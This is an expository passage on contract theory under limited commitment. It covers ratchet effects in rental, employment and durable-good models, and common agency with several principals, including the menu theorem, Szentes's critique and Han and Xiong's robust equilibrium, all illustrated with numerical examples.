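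*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) compares the two kinds of limited commitment for a seller and a buyer whose valuation is private. In the three-year rental example, a long-term lease makes separation possible again. The seller can offer all three years for a total of 4. A high type gains 2, the same as if she waited and rented at 1 for two years. A low type would lose 1 by taking the lease, and she cannot rent for a cheap first year and then leave. The high type can safely reveal herself because the seller can no longer raise her price.

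A long-term lease therefore works much like an outright sale. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a lecture note on Hart and Tirole's model, Liang ranks the seller's profits when the seller would charge the high price in a single period. Full commitment earns the most, selling without commitment and renting under a renegotiable long-term lease come next, with equal profits, and renting year by year earns the least. With only two years, renting year by year earns the same as selling or the long-term lease. In the rental example, a seller who asked 4 for the machine itself would also sell to high types with probability 3/4 and earn 2.8.

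The ranking assumes that the seller recognises the buyer. If buyers are anonymous, a seller who rents year by year earns the full commitment profit, because accepting today cannot affect the price a buyer faces tomorrow. In the example, the seller would charge 2 each year and earn 3.2.

Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, solve for the equilibrium of a two-period procurement model in which the parties can renegotiate. Beccuti and Möller describe the same forces in the version with a buyer: the high type's contract provides the efficient quantity in both periods, while the low type's contract provides too little at first, and the parties later raise the quantity. The low initial quantity makes this contract less attractive to a high type, but it serves no purpose once the types have separated.

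If the parties can renegotiate with almost no delay or cost, such distortions disappear. *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (Strulovici, 2013) shows that every equilibrium then approaches an efficient contract for each type. The principal still receives a positive share of the gains, but it would keep more if it could commit to some inefficiency. Protection also does not always require one contract for the whole relationship. *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information* (Salanie and Rey, 1996) shows that renegotiable short-term contracts can be as efficient as long-term contracts that the parties would never want to renegotiate.

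### Patient parties and no final period

The longer a relationship lasts, the more a high type loses by revealing herself early. *Dynamic Pricing Experiment*, a laboratory study based on Hart and Tirole's model, reports that the theory predicts a constant rental price until close to the end of a fixed horizon. In the rental example, a seller who charged 1 for eight years and then played the two-year game would earn 8 + 2.8 = 10.8 over the ten years, compared with 16 under full commitment.

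In *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, Gerardi and Maestri (2020) remove the final period. A firm offers a worker a menu of one-period contracts, each with a wage and a quality q between 0 and 1. The worker's cost per unit of quality is either high or low. If she rejects the whole menu, the relationship ends for good.

In an example with invented numbers, quality q is worth 6q − 2q² to the firm. The worker's cost is 2q or 4q, plus 0.2 for each period on the job. The efficient quality is 1 for a low-cost worker and 1/2 for a high-cost one, which gives the firm a profit of 1.8 or 0.3 per period if it pays only her cost. Once the firm is convinced that her cost is high, it pays 2.2 for quality 1/2 in every later period. A low-cost worker who had passed for high-cost would therefore gain 1 per period, worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. Adding the two incentive constraints,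 as in the rental example, gives

2(q_L − q_H) ≥ δ/(1 − δ),

where q_L and q_H are the qualities that the low-cost and high-cost workers deliver in the period when they separate. The left side is at most 2, so the firm cannot fully separate the types and keep both if δ is above 2/3.

The firm could still try to learn gradually, but Gerardi and Maestri prove that this does not help as the parties become very patient. The firm can instead always offer the contract that suits a high-cost worker, which earns 0.3 per period but teaches it nothing about the worker's costs. Or it can offer only the contract that suits a low-cost worker, so a high-cost worker leaves at once. If the worker has low costs with probability p, this second option earns an expected 1.8p per period. The firm chooses the first option if p is below 1/6 and the second otherwise.

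At p = 0.2, for example, a patient firm earns 0.36 and employs no high-cost workers. If it could commit, it would keep both types and earn 0.425 by asking high-cost workers for a quality of only 0.375. High-cost workers lose their jobs here because the firm cannot commit.

The conclusion depends on the relationship ending after a refusal. If the firm can instead make new offers after a refusal, Gerardi and Maestri find equilibria in which a patient firm earns almost as much as it would with full commitment. A worker can then reject a harsh offer and wait for a better one, because accepting the harsh offer would lead to a continuation in which she gains nothing. Such continuations can discourage the firm from exploiting what it has learned.

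### Selling something that lasts

With a durable good, unlike a rental, the relationship ends with the first sale, and the seller is tempted to cut the price for buyers who have refused. Skreta (2006) showed that a sequence of posted prices is optimal when the horizon is finite, valuations form a continuum and the seller sees the buyer's choices. Doval and Skreta explain that her method starts from the allocation that each type receives over the whole game, which must satisfy the usual incentive constraints. It then determines which allocations a seller who reoptimises each period would carry out. The argument relies on the last period, in which the best mechanism is known.

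Doval and Skreta's durable-good model has two buyer valuations and no final period, so there is no such starting point. They replace the game between seller and buyer with a game between the seller and later versions of himself, with one version for each belief he might hold. They first use the buyer's binding constraints to write revenue in terms of the allocation alone. Each version of the seller then chooses a mechanism, knowing how a failed sale will change his belief and what the next version will do. This game has a unique solution, from which they construct the best equilibrium of the original game. The seller posts a price each period, but unlike a seller with full commitment, he changes it as refusals make a high valuation less likely. Doval and Skreta also allow the seller to hide the buyer's choice from himself, which Skreta's 2006 analysis did not, but rationing the good earns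 exactly as much as posting prices.

Auctions raise a similar problem because bidders may wait, expecting the seller to lower the reserve price (the least the seller will accept) if the good does not sell. Doval and Skreta cite a 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues as one of several that restrict the seller to choosing reserve prices and find that the lack of commitment reduces profits.

### How richer contracts can help

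Some of the loss attributed to limited commitment arises because the seller can offer too few contracts within a period. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) studies a data broker who sells to producers over time. If the broker can offer a full menu, it earns the commitment payoff immediately, however patient the parties are. The best menu under commitment already serves every type of producer, so nobody is left to receive a better offer later. The broker loses bargaining power only if it is also limited to simpler contracts. A menu does not help the rental seller in this way, because the buyer returns next year.

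A seller who can both sell and rent has another way to separate buyers. Beccuti and Möller assume that the seller is more patient than the buyer and that trade may become impossible in the second period. In this version of the two-year example, the buyer is a high type with probability only 0.3. The buyer discounts the second year by 0.8, the seller does not discount it, and trade is impossible in the second year with probability 0.2.

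If the seller treats both types alike, it can earn at most 1.8. It earns more by offering a choice between renting at 1 and buying at 1.96. A high type gains 1.64 from buying. She would gain the same from renting, which gives her 1 now and another 1 next year if the seller takes her for a low type and trade is still possible. A low type would lose by buying, so she rents. The seller earns 0.3 × 1.96 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.848. Both types get the machine in the first year, so the seller no longer has to turn low types away to separate them from high types.

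Other agents can also discipline the principal. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a principal contracts with many agents, who reveal their types in sequence. If the principal breaks its promises to agents who have already revealed their types, the rest stop revealing anything. This threat makes each agent more willing to be honest, and the best contracts pay agents their rents early. The analysis covers only mechanisms with this sequential form, and the principal might earn more with others.

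*Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about a seller who hears from bidders before choosing an auction. If the seller can choose any mechanism, it will set a higher reserve price for a bidder who has revealed a high valuation, so bidders are reluctant to reveal it. Legal limits on the seller's choice can raise its revenue, sometimes to what it would earn under full commitment. Future bidders can also enforce such limits by colluding against a seller who breaks them, provided the seller's discounted loss from the collusion exceeds its gain from breaking the limit.

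## Several principals and one agent

A principal's discretion also matters to other principals who deal with the same agent. Several regulators may oversee one company, rival interest groups may lobby one official, and a consultant may work for two firms at once. Economists call this common agency. Each principal has to predict what the agent will tell it and what the other principals will do.

Han and Xiong extend continuation equilibrium to this case. Each principal j offers a mechanism Gⱼ: Mⱼ → Xⱼ, and the agent sends each principal a message mⱼ. In their main model, everyone sees all the offers and the full list of messages, m. The principals then choose their discretionary actions yⱼ simultaneously. For fixed contracts, a continuation equilibrium satisfies three conditions:

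1. Each type of agent sends only lists of messages that are best for her, given the contractible actions they lead to and the discretionary actions that all the principals will take. She also gets at least her outside option.
2. After every list m, the action yⱼ(m) is best for principal j, given its posterior pⱼ and the actions that the other principals take after m.
3. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

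Suppose two firms share a consultant who is fast or slow with equal probability. A firm that was her only client would want to assign 60 tasks if she is fast and 30 if she is slow. Each firm wants to assign one task fewer for every two that the other assigns, and its loss is the square of the difference between the number it assigns and the number it wants. If neither firm learns anything about her speed, each assigns 30 tasks, because 45 − 30/2 = 30. If both are sure that she is fast, each assigns 40.

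After any message that the consultant sends in equilibrium, the two firms hold the same belief, since they started with the same prior and saw the same messages. They may disagree after an off-path message. For example, if firm 1 became sure that she is fast and firm 2 became sure that she is slow, firm 1 would assign her 60 tasks and firm 2 would assign her none.

### Why asking for the type is not enough

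A direct mechanism can reproduce any outcome when there is one principal with full commitment. It may not when there are several principals, even if they can commit to everything. The agent then knows the rivals' offers as well as her own type, and a direct mechanism gives her no way to respond to those offers.

Consider two vendors who supply software to the same customer, each in an open or a closed format. The numbers are again invented:

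| Formats | Each vendor's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | 2 | 2 |
| Both closed | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 3 for the closed vendor, 0 for the open one | 0 |

The customer has no private information, so she has only one type and a direct mechanism amounts to a single format. Each vendor then always gains by choosing the closed format, so both choose it and earn 1. If each vendor instead offers a menu with both formats, the customer picks open from each, and both vendors earn 2. If one vendor then withdraws its open format, the customer also switches to the other vendor's closed format, and the vendor who deviated earns 1 instead of 3.

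A vendor could try to get the same result by asking the customer what its rival has offered, but the rival's offer might depend on what she reports about the first vendor's offer, and so on without end. Preston McAfee called this the infinite-regress problem in 1993. The menu avoids it because the customer's choice already reflects everything she knows.

*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) attributes the general result, the menu theorem, to Michael Peters (2001) and to Martimort and Stole (2002). Under full commitment, the principals can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanisms by offering menus of outcomes. Some menu items may be there only to deter a rival, like the closed format in the example, which nobody buys in equilibrium. Feng calls these items "strategic shields".

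The theorem does not identify which menus the principals will offer, since each principal's best menu depends on the others' menus. Feng's method holds the rivals' menus fixed. For each outcome a principal might offer, it calculates the most each type of agent could get by combining that outcome with something from the rivals' menus. Replacing the agent's original payoffs with these turns the principal's problem into an ordinary single-principal problem. But the method finds only equilibria in which every item is chosen by some type, so it misses those that rely on shields.

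### Szentes's critique

The menu theorem assumes that the agent's choice determines what each principal does. In 2009, Balázs Szentes criticised the same assumption in models with several principals and several agents. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, also by Han and Xiong, describes the critique and shows that it applies with one agent too.

The example is matching pennies, in which each of two principals chooses heads or tails. Principal 1 gets 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, principal 2 gets the opposite, and the agent does not care. Suppose both principals let the agent choose for them, and she picks tails for principal 1 and heads for principal 2. Principal 1 gets −1. If it commits to heads instead, the agent can switch principal 2 to tails. She can arrange a mismatch whatever principal 1 commits to, so the outcome is an equilibrium.

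Szentes objected that principal 1 would not accept this, because it could write a contract that keeps the choice of heads or tails for itself. In an equilibrium without randomisation, principal 1 would know what principal 2 was going to do, so it could match that choice and get a payoff of 1. Szentes argued that economists have no reason to rule such contracts out if a principal gains by keeping the choice. Han and Xiong mention a real example, adjustable-rate mortgages, in which the lender still has decisions to make after signing.

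A contract of this kind is a special case of limited commitment. The contractible action x is the set of options the principal keeps, and the discretionary action y is the principal's choice from that set.

The usual objection to the example is that it depends on ruling out randomisation. A principal who commits to tossing a coin gets 0 on average, whatever the agent and the other principal do. The outcome that gives principal 1 only −1 is then not an equilibrium even under ordinary contracts, and keeping the choice guarantees principal 1 no more than tossing the coin would. The 2023 version of *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* credits this point to Peters.

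Han and Xiong accept the objection to the example but not to the general critique. They give other games in which keeping a choice makes new outcomes possible, with or without randomisation. In one of them, two principals each choose 0 or 1, and the agent has the same payoffs as principal 1. Each cell lists the payoff of principal 1 and then that of principal 2:

| | Principal 2 chooses 0 | Principal 2 chooses 1 |
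|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 chooses 0 | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |
| Principal 1 chooses 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Everyone would rather have (1, 1) than (0, 0). But if principal 2's menu includes 1, principal 1 can commit to 0, and the agent will then pick 1 from principal 2. Principal 2 therefore offers only 0, and everyone gets 0. Suppose instead that principal 2 makes the choice itself after seeing principal 1's contract. It will choose 1 if principal 1 commits to 1, and will protect itself by choosing 0 if principal 1 commits to 0. Principal 1 therefore commits to 1, and everyone gets 1.

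Lotteries would change how the principals divide this gain but would not remove it. If principal 1 could commit to choosing 0 with probability 1/9, principal 2 would still be willing to choose 1. Principal 1 would then get about 1.78 on average, and principal 2 would get zero.

### Robust equilibrium

So far the contracts have mostly been fixed. Whether a principal would want to change its contract depends on what would happen next, and several continuation equilibria may follow the change. A single principal can plausibly expect the one it likes best. With several principals, Han and Xiong use a rule from Peters's work that is less favourable to the deviating principal.

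Let Vⱼ(G, e) be principal j's expected payoff when the contracts are G and the parties play the continuation equilibrium e. The pair (G, e) is a robust equilibrium if, for every principal j and every contract G′ⱼ it could offer instead, there is some continuation equilibrium e′ of the new set of contracts with

Vⱼ(G, e) ≥ Vⱼ((G′ⱼ, G₋ⱼ), e′),

where G₋ⱼ stands for the other principals' unchanged contracts. A deviation therefore upsets the equilibrium only if it makes the principal better off in every continuation equilibrium that could follow.

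Under robust equilibrium, an implausible reaction can be enough to deter a sensible change. Take the firm that can pay a flat wage of 60, at an expected cost of 160, or pay 75 for "fast" and 60 for "slow". The second contract costs 115 if fast workers mix and 175 if everyone says "fast". Now add another principal whose contract has no effect on this firm or its workers. Switching from the flat wage to the second contract does not count as a profitable deviation, because the firm might end up paying 175. Yet the equilibrium that costs 175 relies on a belief that the intuitive criterion rejects, and robust equilibrium does not exclude such beliefs.

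Even so, the rule is no more lenient than perfect Bayesian equilibrium applied to the whole game, which also specifies just one continuation equilibrium after each set of offers and requires a deviation to be unprofitable only in that one. "Robust" refers to a principal's freedom to switch to any contract.

A much stricter rule, that a deviation must be unprofitable in every continuation equilibrium, would often leave no equilibrium. Suppose two firms each choose standard A or B after signing. Firm 1 gets 2 and firm 2 gets 1 if both choose A, the payoffs are reversed if both choose B, and both get zero otherwise. Neither both choosing A nor both choosing B would satisfy the stricter rule. If both firms were expected to choose A, firm 2 could add a meaningless message to its contract, and both choosing B is one equilibrium that could follow. If both were expected to choose B, firm 1 could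 add such a message to make A possible.

*On Private Communication in Competing Mechanism Games* (Attar, Campioni and Piaser, 2017) describes a game with two principals and three agents in which a class of equilibria fails. One principal deviates to a mechanism in which only one agent privately learns which decision has been selected. This deviation leads to only one continuation equilibrium, so the parties cannot deter it by playing a worse one. With a single agent, a principal gains nothing from such private signals, because a mechanism without them can produce the same results.

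### Who sees the offers and the messages

Lobbyists in the United States and Canada have to disclose their activities, and critics blame secret contracts for high drug prices in the United States. Secrecy can affect the equilibria only if contracts leave principals some discretion, so that a principal can react when it learns what its rivals have done.

Another of Han and Xiong's examples shows that public messages can help principals coordinate. Two principals each choose a number from 1 to 4, and only the agent knows which of two equally likely states holds. In state A both principals get 8 from (1, 1), and in state B both get 8 from (4, 4). Any other pair gives each principal 1 if its sum is even and −1 if it is odd. The agent gets 1 from the pair (1, 4) and zero from every other pair.

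With plain menus, both principals would have to offer 1 and 4 to reach 8 in both states. The agent would then choose 1 from principal 1 and 4 from principal 2. Suppose instead that each principal lets her choose between the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}, then picks a number from the set she chooses. She chooses {1, 2} from both in state A and {3, 4} from both in state B. If she chose {1, 2} from principal 1 and {3, 4} from principal 2, they would see the mismatch, because her messages are public, and settle on (1, 3) or (2, 4), either of which gives her nothing. If the messages were private, each principal would see only a message it expected, and she would get (1, 4). Even with public messages, she has no strict incentive to be honest, since she is indifferent among all the pairs she can bring about.

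In their 2022 analysis, Han and Xiong work out which contracts are enough for each combination of public and private offers and messages. They let each principal keep a set of options, assume finitely many types and actions, and find that the answer differs between the contracts the principals offer in equilibrium and the deviations one has to check:

| Offers | Messages | Contracts in equilibrium | Deviations to check |
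|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | Plain menus of actions | Sets, with recommendations for one of them |
| Public | Private | Sets with recommendations | Sets, with recommendations for one of them |
| Public | Public | Sets with recommendations | Sets, with recommendations for one of them |
| Private | Public | Sets with recommendations | The same, plus contracts that fix one action whatever the message |

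When everything is private, a principal learns nothing about its rivals after making its offer, so it may as well let the agent choose the principal's action directly. Keeping some of that choice for itself makes no new outcomes possible, but it can eliminate some, as in matching pennies without randomisation. It is therefore not enough to check only deviations to plain menus.

Every row of the last column includes contracts in which the agent chooses a set of actions and, for exactly one of the sets, can also recommend any action in it. They take this form because the 2022 model gives every contract infinitely many messages but only finitely many sets, so at least one set must have enough messages for the agent to recommend each action in it. The other sets may have only one message each.

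When offers are private but messages are public, extra contracts are needed because they affect what principals can infer from the messages. Suppose that principal 1 hears the agent tell principal 2 "{3, 4}". If every possible contract used such messages literally, principal 1 would know that principal 2 was about to choose 3 or 4. If a contract can also fix the action at 1 whatever the agent says, principal 1 cannot be sure, because it has not seen principal 2's contract. Allowing such contracts widens the range of beliefs that principal 1 may hold after an unexpected message, and some equilibria depend on these beliefs.

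### Public contracting

The 2026 paper separates contractible from discretionary actions from the start and gives a simpler answer when offers and messages are both public. Its Theorem 2 shows that menus with recommendations produce exactly the allocations that robust equilibria can produce when the principals may use any mechanism. No smaller class of contracts does so if there are at least as many types as combinations of contractible actions.

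In the earlier example with five feasible pairs, two principals with three contracts each can offer nine combinations. If they could also leave out some of the recommendations, they could offer 961.

The theorem concerns allocations, and the contracts themselves may need more messages. Suppose two firms offer menus with recommendations, and firm 1 considers switching to a contract that takes no recommendations. The continuation equilibrium that makes a similar change unprofitable may require the worker to recommend a light workload to firm 1 in some cases and a heavy one in others, which she can no longer do through her message to firm 1 after the switch.

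Han and Xiong solve this by letting the worker send the missing information to firm 2. They add a space to each firm's contract where she can list all the messages she would have sent under the original contracts. What she writes there does not affect the contractible actions. Since all messages are public, firm 1 reads what she wrote to firm 2 and responds as it would have to a direct recommendation. The enlarged contracts lead to the same allocation as the original ones and are robust against every possible deviation.

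### Private contracting

This solution fails if each principal sees only its own contract and the message sent to it. A principal can then benefit from refusing advice, because nobody else can pass the advice on.

The following example simplifies one from Han and Xiong's proof. Two clients share a consultant, and each schedules her work early or late. Her project is urgent or flexible with equal probability, and only she knows which:

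| Project | Both early | Both late |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 2 for everyone | 0 for the consultant and client 2, −100 for client 1 |
| Flexible | 2 for everyone | 2 for the consultant and client 2, 1 for client 1 |

If the schedules differ, everyone gets zero, except that client 1 always loses 100 by scheduling an urgent project late.

Suppose the consultant recommends "early" to both clients when the project is urgent and "late" to both when it is flexible. The clients follow this advice, and client 1 gets 1.5 on average. If client 1 refuses to take recommendations, it cannot tell the two cases apart, so it always chooses early to avoid the loss of 100. The consultant's best response is to always recommend "early" to client 2. Client 1 then gets 2 in the only continuation equilibrium, so the original outcome is not robust.

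It would be robust if the messages were public. The consultant could still say "late" to client 2 when the project is flexible. Client 1 would see this and choose late as well, so client 1 would gain nothing by refusing advice in that continuation equilibrium.

Under private contracting, we therefore have to consider both plain menus and menus with recommendations. Han and Xiong prove that the two classes together are enough for robust equilibrium. They also prove that no smaller collection is enough when the sets of actions are finite and there are enough types. In the example with five feasible pairs, each principal now has six contracts to consider instead of three.

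Beliefs are also more complicated, because a principal has to guess what the others have offered and been told. After a message that has positive probability in equilibrium, the principal must believe that the others have offered their equilibrium contracts and will act as planned. It uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs about the agent's type and what she has told the others. After an unexpected message, it may believe anything about her type, the other principals' contracts, the messages they received and what they will do next. For example, if the consultant sends client 1 an unexpected message, client 1 may conclude that client 2 has changed its contract, even though only the consultant has departed from the equilibrium.

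The only restriction is that the principal cannot consider contracts that the model rules out. A contract that the model allows can therefore affect the equilibria even if nobody offers it. When one principal deviates, the other principals cannot see it, so they keep the same contracts, beliefs and plans, and only the agent and the deviating principal adjust.

### Two firms and one worker

Han and Xiong apply robust equilibrium to an extension of their labour example in which one worker can work for two firms. Each firm j commits to a level of support xⱼ and later sets a work intensity yⱼ. The worker's type θ is uniformly distributed between 3 and 4. If she stays with firm j, its payoff is

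(1 + βxₖ)yⱼθ − xⱼ²,

where xₖ is the other firm's support and β = 17/21. Support from one firm thus makes her more productive at the other. She decides separately whether to stay with each firm, and she stays with firm j if yⱼ² is at most xⱼθ.

Suppose first that each firm can make only a single offer of support. As in the example with one firm, it is best to keep every type, so each firm raises the intensity until the lowest type is indifferent, which gives yⱼ = √(3xⱼ). The average type is 3.5, so firm j chooses xⱼ to maximise

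3.5(1 + βxₖ)√(3xⱼ) − xⱼ².

Setting the derivative equal to zero gives its best response:

xⱼ = [(1 + βxₖ) × 7√3/8]^(2/3).

If the other firm offers no support, the best response is 1.32, the same as with one firm. If the other firm offers 1.32, the best response is 2.14, and if it offers 2.14, the best response is 2.58. The sequence converges to 3. When xₖ = 3, the term 1 + βxₖ is 24/7, the expression in square brackets is 3√3, and xⱼ is exactly 3. Both firms therefore offer support of 3 and set an intensity of 3. All types stay with both firms, and each firm earns 36 − 9 = 27.

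As before, neither firm wants to raise the intensity afterwards, because too many workers would leave. But both firms would gain if both offered a little more support. At the equilibrium, an extra unit of support from one firm would raise the other's payoff by about 8.5, but neither takes this into account.

Under the assumptions of Han and Xiong's Proposition 5, every equilibrium allocation of the game with single offers is also a robust equilibrium allocation when firms may use any mechanism, so a firm cannot do better by deviating to a menu or a more elaborate mechanism. The proof holds the other firm's offer fixed, which reduces the deviating firm's problem to the one with a single principal, where one offer is enough.

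The assumptions behind this reduction are strong:

1. The worker's payoff is the sum of what she gets from each firm. This excludes a worker whose jobs compete for the same time or energy, since a heavier load at one would then make her more likely to leave the other.
2. Each firm cares about the other's support but not about the intensity it sets.
3. The worker can leave one firm and stay with the other.
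4. The conditions for the single-offer result hold for each firm separately, including the restriction to equilibria in which each pair chosen by those who stay has positive probability.
5. After any deviation, there is a continuation equilibrium in which the worker's message to the deviating firm does not affect what she gets from the other.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy when messages are public. If the worker's choice from firm 1's menu revealed that her type was above 3.5, firm 2 would learn this too and raise her intensity from 3 to about 3.24. She would therefore have to consider firm 2's reaction when choosing from firm 1's menu. Han and Xiong describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not suggest that most relationships satisfy them.

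The leniency of robust equilibrium matters less here because the proof shows that the deviation is unprofitable in every continuation equilibrium that satisfies the fourth and fifth assumptions, not only in an especially bad one. Private contracting makes the fifth assumption easier to satisfy, because firm 2 never sees what the worker tells firm 1. Firm 1 can take firm 2's support and intensity as given unless the worker can report firm 1's deviation through her message to firm 2.
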